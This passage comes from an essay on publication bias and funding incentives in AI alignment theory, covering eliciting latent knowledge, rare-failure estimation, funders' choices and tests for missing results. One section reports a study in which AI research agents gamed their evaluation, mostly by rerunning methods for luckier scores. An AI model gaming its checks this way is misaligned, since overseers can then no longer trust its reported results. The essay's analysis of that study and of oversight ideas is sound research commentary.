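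Finally, a low success rate can mean that a solution is hard to find or that none exists, and the count alone doesn't show which. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a worst-case solution exists at 50%, roughly Christiano's estimate in the 2021 report. If each entry had a 1% chance of finding an existing solution, 197 failures should lower that estimate to 12%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the same failures should lower it only to 45%.

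In a discussion of the results, someone at ARC put the chance at perhaps a third. After about nine months of work on the problem, the same person felt that ARC had mostly ruled out a solution by a "simple trick" but had not found any core obstruction. The contest fits that judgement well, since many people looked for a simple trick and kept proposing the same few, which ARC found a way to break.

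### From asking the predictor to estimating its failures

ARC next tried to solve the vault problem without a reporter. The predictor usually predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers understood why it makes that prediction, they could flag any forecast made for a different reason.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) looked for a mathematical theory of such explanations, based on what it called heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate without a proof, for instance by treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. The paper described two hoped-for applications in machine learning, understanding why a model makes its predictions and estimating the probability of rare failures, but warned that neither was straightforward. ARC later described its focus as trying to combine formal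 verification, which proves facts about a system, with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the workings inside a neural network.

The second hope has since become the main one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) imagines a model $M$ and a checker $C$ that outputs 1 if the model's behaviour is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,C(M(x))\,],$$

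the probability of catastrophe on an input $x$ drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Testing random inputs won't reveal it if catastrophes are very rare. The difficulty is the same as with the contest. A million tests without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about three in a million, which would still allow 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the most recent overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains how ARC hopes to do better. The author, who does not claim to speak for the whole organisation, wants estimates that never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. In one example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If a random sample of 1,000 numbers contains 520 with an even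 count and 480 with an odd one, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator presumes that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another, so it counts only the numbers it has checked and returns $40/2^{30}$, which is almost zero. This caution matters because a trained model, unlike a list of numbers, may behave well on the inputs that people test and badly elsewhere.

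The overview's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any type of network, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances. ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for multilayer perceptrons (a simple type of neural network) with random weights. The networks that matter for safety are trained, and they contain structure that random networks lack. The author says that ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand" when it comes to finding and using that structure. The author also says in advance what would count against the programme, which few research programmes do, by writing that continued failure on these problems would be "a huge red flag".

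In 2022 ARC rejected contest proposals to recognise a human simulator from its internal workings, giving the counterexample of a scrambled simulator that might be impossible to recognise. The overview still treats scrambling as a threat to any analysis of a finished network, and proposes to get around it by watching the network during training.

### What became of the original problem

ELK in the worst case remains unsolved, and nobody has proved it impossible. ARC has turned instead to estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe. The closest successor to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. The overview says that this method might distinguish a good outcome from hacked cameras, as the vault problem requires. But it lists the method as an optional ingredient, reports that nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture,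 and says that it is "mostly on the back burner".

So ARC has been open about setting aside the successor. It does not seem to have said as plainly that it stopped working on ELK as originally posed, and the overview never mentions ELK by name. Nor does ARC seem to have published a verdict on its optimistic forecast of 2021, which was that by the end of 2022 it would either be much closer to solving the problem or understand much better what makes it difficult. Other groups have taken it up, among them EleutherAI, whose project page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* still describes it as a core difficulty in alignment. (John Wentworth's complaint about easy problems uses a researcher who drifts away from ELK as an example.)

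The public count of attempts also stops in February 2022. ARC's own researchers must have tried and dropped many ideas since then, but there is no count of them. ARC has launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find better ways of estimating how random networks behave. The contest may produce a useful new success rate, but it would be for an idealised problem, and a high rate would not make the 197 failures on ELK less discouraging.

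## Funders' judgements of theory, and the charge that easy problems win

John Wentworth complains that alignment research favours easy problems, most fully in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). His complaint is partly about money. If funders renew the grants of people with visible results, a hard problem can lose its researchers as well as the record of their failed attempts.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

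Wentworth compares researchers who work where progress is easy to see, instead of where the important problem lies, to the drunk man in an old joke. The man searches for his keys under a streetlight because "this is where the light is", although he lost them in the park.

He then imagines two newcomers who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. She comes to understand why it is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him. The funders can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can't easily tell whether it will ever help anyone survive advanced AI. If this happens across a whole field, most of the remaining researchers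 will be working on easy problems.

Alice spent months on a failed attempt that produced no paper. She also takes what she learned with her, so the next person to try the problem starts from scratch.

Wentworth concedes in a parenthesis that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. This concession is important because his selection argument implies that the field would fill with people working on easy problems whether or not those problems are important. The crowding is therefore not evidence for or against their importance, and the claim that they are the wrong problems needs separate support. Wentworth says he takes that claim as given and links to other posts that argue for it.

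He also thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because many people avoid hard problems from the start. In another of his examples, Carol notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors its supervisors rely on. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as claiming that the problem is impossible without some extra assumption. An outsider could not distinguish this from the work of a researcher who tried the hard problem, failed, and then legitimately proved a theorem under idealised assumptions.

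### How money moves a field without changing minds

A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose a field has 100 funded researchers, half on easy problems and half on hard ones. In each round of grants, 80% of the researchers on easy problems and 20% of those on hard ones produce results, and funders renew only the grants that produced results. If newcomers fill the vacancies in the same proportions as the researchers who stayed, the ratio of easy to hard quadruples every round. After three rounds it is 64 to 1, and 98 of the 100 work on easy problems, even though no researcher or funder has changed their views.

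But the outcome depends heavily on which problems newcomers choose. If half of them always choose hard problems, regardless of what established researchers do, the field settles at 80% easy problems and 20% hard ones.

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described a similar process in medicine, which they called industrial selection. Without bribing or persuading anyone, a drug company can find and fund scientists whose honest choice of method already tends to favour its product. Those scientists then publish more, and others copy their methods because they look successful. The process requires only that scientists start with different methods and that the profession rewards productivity.

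Their main historical example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers often judged these drugs by whether the irregular beats stopped, which seemed a good sign that patients would live longer. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths.

Wentworth tells a similar story about AI companies. A hypothetical chief executive who wants to win the race to build powerful AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety. The other's views can be stretched to permit racing, so the company adopts a version of them. Neither thinker has been corrupted. This is only an illustration, and Wentworth gives no evidence that any company chose its safety strategy this way.

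Charities and governments have no product to sell, so industrial selection in the strict sense doesn't apply to them. Their funding can still have the same effect if it favours a trait that has little to do with importance, and quick results may be such a trait. Holman and Bruner warned that independent funding can worsen the bias if it goes to whoever already has the most impressive record. Alignment also has no equivalent of the trial that exposed the heart drugs, since nobody can yet check whether today's measures of progress predict how a system far more capable than people will behave.

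### Is it wrong to work on easy problems?

Wentworth's post drew many replies from other researchers. One critic argued that what Wentworth calls streetlighting is an efficient way to choose problems, and goes wrong only when people can't also choose by relevance. On this view, Carol's excuses are mostly sound technique. Textbooks on problem-solving recommend adding an assumption and solving the simpler version, as long as someone later returns to the harder one.

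The same critic pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong about something, and a person who commits to a "core" problem may spend years on one that turns out not to matter. The critic guessed that such stubbornness has harmed the field as much as streetlighting has. One example was MIRI's work on decision theory, which MIRI may have favoured partly because it could hire people for that problem most easily. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, the streetlight effect had already influenced the programme that many people now associate with hard problems.

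Tractable work can also teach researchers what the hard problem is. Wentworth gives debate to Bob as his easy topic, yet Barnes and Christiano learned how serious obfuscated arguments are by trying debate with people. This only helps if someone tests the easy result under harder conditions and reports what happens. If Bob had kept proving theorems about debaters with unlimited computing power, he would have learned much less.

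Another researcher compared alignment with AI research. Many linguists and computer scientists once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that avoided the real problem of language, but the networks then overtook the approaches that addressed it directly. The field advanced quickly even though most AI papers contributed nothing to the networks' success. Wentworth replied that he objects more to the popularity of poor work than to its quantity. The other researcher answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too, since many academics disliked the language model GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how performance improves with scale.

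The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out a difference in feedback. Researchers can measure whether a larger language model predicts text better, so an unpopular researcher could prove the doubters wrong within months. Alignment researchers have tests like that for some failures of present systems but not for the long-term problem Wentworth cares about, so a popular mistake could last much longer.

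Several people also disputed details of his examples. One thought he was far too confident about Alice, because no theorem rules out a solution to her problem and researchers too often stop at the first obstacle. Alice may be right that she is making no progress, but her leaving after a few months is weak evidence of whether somebody else could. Wentworth also blames recruitment through university clubs, and says the field needs people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. Someone who works at MATS, one of the training programmes he mentions, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates.

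The dispute is not between theory and experiment. Bob's topic has produced several theorems, and in the discussion Wentworth spoke fairly well of interpretability, which is largely experimental. He said it might plausibly be on course to deal with the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

### Open Philanthropy's call of 2025

Few funders write down which problems they think are tractable. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) did so for 21 areas of technical work, on which it expected to spend roughly \$40 million in five months, typically in grants of \$50,000 to \$5 million. It marked eight areas as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three others, and it gave its reasons in an accompanying guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The table shows the areas that matter most for theory and the one experimental area that faced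 the high bar.

| Area | Standing | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internal workings | Favourite, for people with strong theoretical backgrounds | Ideally, ordinary sampling should be able to check the estimates |
| Theory of inductive biases (which solutions training tends to find when several fit the data) | Neither favoured nor discouraged | Must not rely heavily on unrealistic assumptions |
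| Conceptual work on AI risk, including the nature of agency | High bar | Appeal exceeds tractability; evaluators may lack expertise |
| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | High bar | No clear progress so far; evaluators may lack expertise |
| Designing more transparent models | High bar | Same wording as for agency |

Open Philanthropy wrote that research on agency had historically had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". Wentworth worries that people avoid hard problems, whereas this funder worries that clever people stay with them because they are so interesting. Both could be true of different people. A researcher who depends on short grants has good reason to leave a problem that yields no results, while one with secure funding can happily work on it for a decade.

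Open Philanthropy used the same words about designing transparent models, where it expected applicants to build a working language model, so the remark was not aimed at mathematics as such. It also favoured at least one kind of theory, estimating rare misbehaviour, which the Alignment Research Center took up after its work on eliciting latent knowledge. The guide recommends this problem partly because people can test the answers. If a bad output occurs once in 10,000 runs, researchers can compare a theorist's estimate with a count from a few million runs before trusting the method on rarer events.

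Its condition for the theory of inductive biases would have excluded much of the work in earlier sections. Applicants had to avoid relying on assumptions that fail in realistic settings and check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. The off-switch game and the first debate theorem would probably not have qualified. The condition helps prevent readers from mistaking idealised theorems for solutions, but it could also exclude an unrealistic first step in a research programme that would later have become realistic.

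Even the moonshots needed a strong case that their central problems were tractable, and a strong record of research in some difficult domain with little feedback. These are reasonable requirements for large amounts of funding, but Alice would have trouble meeting them, because she has an honest failure to show and no argument that the next attempt will succeed.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and was not meant to rank the objectively most important research. The list therefore partly reflects what those evaluators felt able to assess.

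The call shows what Open Philanthropy meant to favour, which may differ from what it funded. Finding out how theory fared would require the rejected applications as well as the grants, sorted by area.

### Why a funder that can't judge sets a high bar

A funder's lack of expertise can hold a field back even if its evaluators are fair, because of a statistical effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose a funder scores many proposals and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the proposal's true value plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The winner still tends to be worth less than its score, because a proposal is more likely to come top if its error is positive.

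The size of the disappointment depends on how large the errors are. Let true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, let the errors be independent of them with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and let both follow a normal distribution. A proposal with score $X$ then has an expected true value of

$$E[V \mid X] = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(X - \mu).$$

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. In that case, if the average proposal is worth 50 and the best one scores 80, the funder should expect the best one to be worth 65, because half of its 30-point lead is likely to be luck. A funder can correct for this by marking down every high score, and should mark scores down further where its evaluators are less reliable.

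Suppose that experimental and theoretical proposals are equally good, with an average value of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that a proposal deserves money if it is worth at least 60. About 16% of the proposals in each field deserve it. The evaluators know the experimental field well, so their errors there have a standard deviation of 5. In theory, which they know less well, it is 20. (All these figures are invented.)

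| | Experimental | Theoretical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposals that deserve funding | 16% | 16% |
| Share of a high score's lead that is real | 80% | 20% |
| Score needed for an expected value of 60 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Proposals funded | 13% | 1.3% |

The funder treats every applicant fairly, given what it knows, but supports ten times as many experimental proposals as theoretical ones. Anyone who saw only the grants might conclude that theorists have few good ideas. If better reviewers cut the errors in judging theoretical proposals from 20 to 10, the share of those proposals funded would rise from 1.3% to about 8%.

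A funder that took scores at face value would make the opposite mistake. Larger errors make the theory scores more extreme, so 33% of the theoretical proposals would score at least 60, compared with 19% of the experimental ones. Many of those theory grants would then disappoint. After some years, the funder might well say that theory has an appeal out of proportion to its tractability, even though the two fields are equally good in this example. It is unknown whether anything like this happened at Open Philanthropy. Its remark could also be true, and research on agency could be less tractable than the average area on its list.

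The calculation shows that funders can sensibly set a high bar when they know little about a field, so outsiders shouldn't treat the bar as a measure of the field's quality. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI in 2016 and 2017 are consistent with this, since the larger one followed a single review by an unusually well-qualified expert.

### Two British programmes

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, made a large bet on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. Ammann describes the programme's original aims, from early 2024, in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme was meant to show that advanced AI can do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper",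 which lets an AI's plan through if the plan is proven to meet a safety specification.

Critics of formal verification object that a proof is about a mathematical model, while the AI acts in the real world. A controller may provably keep a modelled power grid stable, but the real grid may have a faulty sensor that the model leaves out. Someone must also define "safe", and the proof can't show that the definition is right. Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. The programme also plans to monitor systems while they run and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model.

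She also grants that nobody may be able to find an ordinary proof for a neural network that controls a grid. The programme's alternative is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. A classic example is an energy-like quantity that falls at every step, whatever state the system is in, which guarantees that the system settles down. An AI can search for such a quantity, and a small trusted program can check it.

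The programme changed direction in late 2025. ARIA (2025) had invited proposals, due by 1 October, for a team to work on AI systems for the programme from the start of 2026 until the end of 2027, but it stopped the selection soon afterwards. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, said he had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would not choose a team. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the abilities the team was meant to develop anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's mathematical tools.

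Ammann says the aims also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, he has since become technical adviser and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

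One reason is that other people would do part of the work, and the other is political. Neither is a finding that the original problem was intractable, so the change shouldn't count as a failed attempt at mathematical guarantees for powerful AI. But a verified firewall, however useful, wouldn't count as a success at that problem either, because it would solve an easier one. The programme's name hasn't changed, so a future reader could easily credit it with solving the original problem.

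Ammann wants the planned software in which AI agents develop proofs to save their failed attempts as well as their successful ones. If it works as intended, it would automatically record failures that might otherwise go unreported.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offers grants to outside researchers to fill specific gaps in a safety argument, as it does for debate. Some of these gaps are purely theoretical. ARIA's programme, by contrast, lets one director redirect a large sum after a few conversations, as Dalrymple did. The institute spreads its risk over many smaller questions, and because it states them in advance, outsiders can later see which remain unanswered. However, researchers can apply to work only on problems that are already clear enough to state, and solving all of them would achieve little if the safety argument were wrong.

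### Automated researchers on measurable problems

Alignment research can go very well where researchers can measure the outcome. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set AI agents to work on ten well-known failures of language models. These include flattering the user, deceiving people when under pressure, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

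For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on several public tests. On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}.$$

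A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed a quarter of the remaining gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across the tests, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve the score on even one test.

On all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

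Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing results. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so the optimizer's curse applies here too. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about 3 points (an invented figure), the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

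Some of the agents took advantage of this. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described it as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. The test that the agents never saw protects well against this kind of cheating, because a lucky score on one test doesn't carry over to another.

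The headline results don't show that the models became worse at following instructions. This ability fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The study's check on general ability allowed these drops because it could reliably detect only larger ones.

The success rate also depends on how the researchers chose the problems. They picked failures that people already know how to measure, and paired each with a model that had room to improve. They say their results may not carry over to research on tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

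Automation could strengthen the selection that Wentworth describes. An agent costs about \$4 an hour to run, excluding the hardware that trains the models, while the study paid its human researchers \$150. As attempts on measurable problems get cheaper, successes on them will multiply, and those areas will look even stronger to a funder that counts successes. But the price difference is also a reason to move people to problems that have no test, because human researchers are worth more there if machines can cheaply improve scores on public tests.

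### When tractable work is a wise bet

A funder can pay for tractable work and still think that alignment as a whole is very hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that safe superintelligence requires solutions to ten independent problems. Nine have an 80% chance of being solved in time and the tenth has a 5% chance. The average chance is 72.5%, but the chance of solving all ten is $0.8^9 \times 0.05$, or about 0.7%.

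A funder with one more grant to give should compare how much it would raise the chance of overall success if spent on each problem. If the grant would raise the chance of solving one of the easier problems from 80% to 90%, the chance of overall success grows by an eighth. Spending the same money on the hard problem does more if it would raise its chance of being solved from 5% to 6%, an increase of a fifth, and less if it would only raise it to 5.2%. So the easier problem can be the right choice even when overall success is very unlikely. A funder may also value a partial solution for its own sake. A model that ignores instructions hidden in documents is useful today, whatever happens with superintelligence.

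The 5% figure has to come from evidence about the hard problem itself, such as how many people have tried it, for how long, and how they failed. Neither choice provides that evidence, and neither do successes on the other nine. If people take those successes as a sign that the whole problem is going well, the funder's wise bet has led them to a false belief.

In its guide, Open Philanthropy steered most applicants towards areas where it expected progress, but wrote that it was "extremely far from certain" that current research directions would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. It offered planning grants of three or six months to people with an entirely new idea.

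## How such bias can be detected

Researchers look for publication bias in two main ways. They can search published results for statistical traces of missing studies, or they can start from a list of everything people set out to study and find out what happened to each item. Searching for traces takes much less work because the papers are already there, but the standard tools for it require effect sizes and error bars, which theorems don't have.

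### Traces that missing studies leave

A funnel plot shows each study of the same question as a dot, placed by the size of the effect it found and by its precision. Large studies cluster near the true value and small ones scatter widely on both sides, so the dots should form a funnel. If a drug has a small effect and researchers publish only significant results, the funnel will be missing one side of its wide end. A trial with 50 patients in each group has to find an effect of about 0.39 standard deviations to reach significance, while a trial with 800 in each group needs only about 0.10, so the published small trials will all report large effects.

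A funnel plot can be asymmetric for reasons other than publication bias, such as small trials enrolling sicker patients who benefit more. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, add that funnel plots assume comparable outcomes across studies, and that the conclusion can depend on the measure of precision used.

A p-curve uses only the significant results. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and results below 0.05 usually count as significant. If there is no effect, all p-values are equally likely, so only 20% of the significant ones fall below 0.01. If the effect is real and each study has a 50% chance of detecting it, about 54% do. The curve can show whether a set of published significant results reflects a real effect, but not how many nonsignificant results went unpublished.

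*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* describes another method, the Test for Excess Significance, which estimates how likely a set of experiments would be to succeed at least as often as they did if they were all properly run and fully reported. For example, ten experiments that each have a 50% chance of success will all succeed about one time in a thousand. Ten reported successes out of ten would therefore be reason to suspect that the researchers left out failures or adjusted their analyses until they succeeded.

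A selection model goes further and estimates how strongly publication favours success. The opening section's odds formula is a very simple one. Rearranged, it reads

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\text{odds of success in print}}{\text{true odds of success}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the chances that a success and a failure reach print. Anyone can count the odds in print. The true odds have to come from somewhere else, and for statistical tests, theory can supply them.

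### A discipline with hardly any null results

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to code 101,475 political science articles published in 156 journals since 2010. Of the 39,820 articles that use statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract and 18% reported at least one null result. Only 1.7%, or roughly 680 articles, reported only null results in the abstract, which is the paper's best-known figure.

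To work out how many null results there should be, Briggs and colleagues start from an estimate that the average test in the discipline has a 25% chance of detecting a real effect. They also assume, generously, that 75% of the hypotheses are true. The share of tests that come out significant is then

$$0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.20,$$

where 0.05 is the chance of a false alarm. If each article tested one hypothesis, the true odds of success would be 1 to 4, but the odds in print are 94 to 1.7, or about 55 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 220.

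Most articles test several hypotheses, and a study with five independent tests would find nothing significant only a third of the time. Briggs and colleagues calculate that when such a study finds nothing significant, it has about a 3.8% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. They assume that a study with at least one significant result is always published, so the ratio between the two chances falls to about 26. Across the assumptions they consider reasonable, they estimate a ratio between 10 and 100.

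This covers everything that happens between running a test and publishing an abstract. Some authors abandon the project, some try other analyses, and some report the null result on page 20 and leave it out of the abstract. Selection was weaker among preregistered studies, whose authors had recorded their plans beforehand, but even there only 6.3% of abstracts were purely null. (Researchers who choose to preregister may differ from the rest, so preregistration need not be the cause.)

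### Why the tests fail for theorems

Funnel plots and p-curves cannot be used to detect publication bias in theorems. A funnel plot shows how estimates of an effect scatter because of sampling error, but a theorem has no effect size or sampling error, and everyone who checks a correct proof gets the same answer. A theorem also has no p-value to include in a p-curve.

The deeper difficulty is that all these tests compare the published record with what chance would have produced without selection. Statistical theory predicts how often a study with a given sample size should fail, but no theory does this for attempts on an open problem. Suppose a literature contains 24 successes and two failures, so the odds in print are 12 to 1. If half of all attempts succeed, the ratio $a/b$ of the publication probabilities for successes and failures is 12. The ratio is 108 if a tenth succeed and about 1,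 meaning almost no bias, if 92% succeed, and the 26 papers contain no evidence of which success rate is right.

An analyst might use the strength of a theorem's assumptions in place of an effect size, but this would not distinguish cherry-picking from good practice. If theorists add assumptions until a proof goes through, many theorems should have only just enough of them, much as manipulated p-values cluster just below 0.05. However, mathematicians also routinely remove any assumption that a proof doesn't need, which produces the same pattern.

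Even the political science study does not cover theorems. It counts an article as statistical only if the article quantifies the uncertainty of an empirical estimate, so its 39,820 articles include no purely theoretical papers, which are common in political science.

### Following every study on a list

Researchers with a complete list of studies don't have to guess how many failed. Franco and colleagues had such a list in the TESS records of survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. They found that strong results were about three times as likely to be published as null ones, as the opening section reports.

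Franco and colleagues began with all 249 studies that TESS ran from 2002 to 2012. They left out studies from 2013 because those researchers had not had time to publish. They searched for papers online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They excluded seven studies that appeared in book chapters and 21 whose publication status or results they could not determine, which left 221. Based on the researchers' own descriptions, 41% of these had strong results, 37% mixed and 22% null. Franco and colleagues relied on those descriptions partly because TESS proposals were not public, so an outsider often could not tell which analyses the researchers had planned.

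Every study had passed peer review before it ran, and TESS required adequate sample sizes, so poor quality was unlikely to explain why some went unpublished. The list also showed that researchers never wrote up 65% of the null studies. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results had no significant relationship with publication: about 57% of the null manuscripts were published, compared with about 63% of the strong ones. Examining only journals' rejection letters would therefore have missed nearly all of the bias.

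Franco and colleagues also received 26 detailed emails from authors who had not written up null results. Fifteen thought such a paper had no chance of publication, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with smaller, less representative samples.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025), in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, repeated the analysis for later TESS projects. Researchers still tended not to write up null results, but the tendency was much weaker than in the previous decade. In an earlier working paper, Moniz and colleagues also found that once a researcher had submitted a manuscript, statistical significance made no difference to whether it was published.

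The TESS ratio of 3 is far below the 26 or 220 for political science. Some of the gap may be real, since TESS experiments are unusually good and researchers competed to run them. But the two methods also measure different things. A study with four null results and one significant one might be classed as "mixed" or "null" in the TESS data, while its abstract could mention only the significant one. The political science figures also depend on assumptions about statistical power and how many hypotheses are true, whereas the TESS figure comes from counting.

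Many results can go unreported without biasing the ones that are reported. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, took hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomised trials and looked for the results eight or nine years later. They found no results for 58% of the hypotheses, but 64% of the results they did find were null, so economists had not been withholding null results wholesale.

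The team tested ways of recovering the missing results. A reminder with an empty form did not increase the share of results available. A form that the team had pre-filled with each hypothesis and the closest published result it could find raised the share by about six percentage points. Offering authors a research assistant for 30 hours or \$1,500 on top of the form did not raise it further. The recovered results were null about as often as those already public, which is some evidence that the missing results were not much worse, at least among those that authors could still find.

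### A pilot study of alignment papers

The closest thing to a direct measurement in alignment covers only ten papers, which Navaie (2026) coded for five good practices in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Four of the papers concerned training models on human ratings, three concerned testing models for unsafe behaviour, two concerned the inner workings of neural networks and one concerned robustness. None of these four categories was formal theory.

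None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8%. When a sample of $n$ papers contains no examples, the upper limit under the method Navaie used is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{3.84}{10 + 3.84} \approx 27.8\%, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The interval assumes that the ten papers are a random sample and that the coding has no errors. One person did all the coding, so it is not yet known how often a second coder would have disagreed. The measure is also somewhat unfair to authors, since a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears. Navaie presents the pilot as indicative only and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. If none of 30 papers had an independent check, the interval's upper limit would fall to about 11%.

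Complete reporting bears more directly on publication bias, and only one of the ten papers met that standard. Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers against a proposed eight-principle code of research conduct. All eight scored zero on the principle that covers reporting failures, disclosing conflicts of interest and correcting errors. Navaie chose these papers for breadth rather than at random, and a second coder scored only three of them, so this mainly tested whether the scoring works.

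Navaie's code would also place few requirements on much theoretical work. Its requirements increase with the stakes, and early conceptual work is in the lowest tier, where researchers must label conjectures, record uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. The duty to report null results begins one tier up, with "empirical alignment claims". A theorem used to argue that a method is safe would face stricter requirements, but a failed proof would hardly ever be used that way.

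A version for theory would need different questions. For a proof, an outside check might be a machine-checked version or a correction like the one three outsiders made to the theorem on prover-estimator debate. Complete reporting might mean listing the stronger statements the authors tried to prove before settling for the published one.

### Following grants, and what silence allows

The closest equivalent of the TESS list in formal alignment research is a funder's list of grants. A reviewer could take every grant for theoretical work in some period and find out what each one produced. The applications would also show what the researchers set out to prove, so the reviewer could tell whether a published theorem is that result or an easier one.

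Some grantees won't answer, but the reviewer can still limit the damage. Suppose a funder paid for 60 projects, 40 of them reported an outcome, and 24 of those succeeded. It is tempting to quote a success rate of 24 out of 40, or 60%. But if all 20 silent projects failed, the true rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%, and if they all succeeded, it is 44 out of 60, or 73%. In general, with $N$ projects, $R$ reports and $S$ reported successes,

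$$\frac{S}{N} \;\le\; \text{true success rate} \;\le\; \frac{S + (N - R)}{N}.$$

These bounds assume nothing about why people stayed silent. The distance between them is the share of projects that are missing, here a third, so the only way to narrow them without further assumptions is to find out what happened to more projects. Suppose the reviewer reaches 15 of the 20 silent grantees and learns that three succeeded and 12 failed:

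| | From the reports alone | After reaching 15 more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known successes | 24 | 27 |
| Known failures | 16 | 28 |
| Unknown | 20 | 5 |
| True success rate | 40% to 73% | 45% to 53% |
| How much likelier successes were to be reported at first ($a/b$) | 0.55 to 2.25 | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The reports alone are compatible with a bias in either direction. If all the unreported projects had succeeded, failures would have been more likely to be reported than successes. After the follow-up, the whole range for $a/b$ is above 1, so successes were originally more likely to be reported, and the 60% figure is too high. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a few weeks of emails could reveal the direction of the bias.

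The bounds depend on what counts as a success. If six of the 24 reported successes were theorems about an easier problem than the one in the application, and the reviewer counts them as failures, the original range drops to between 30% and 63%. Some grants can't be scored this way because they have no stated problem to check against, such as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI for general support. A list of grants also leaves out unfunded attempts, and there may be many of these in alignment theory.

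### Following problems and checking assumptions

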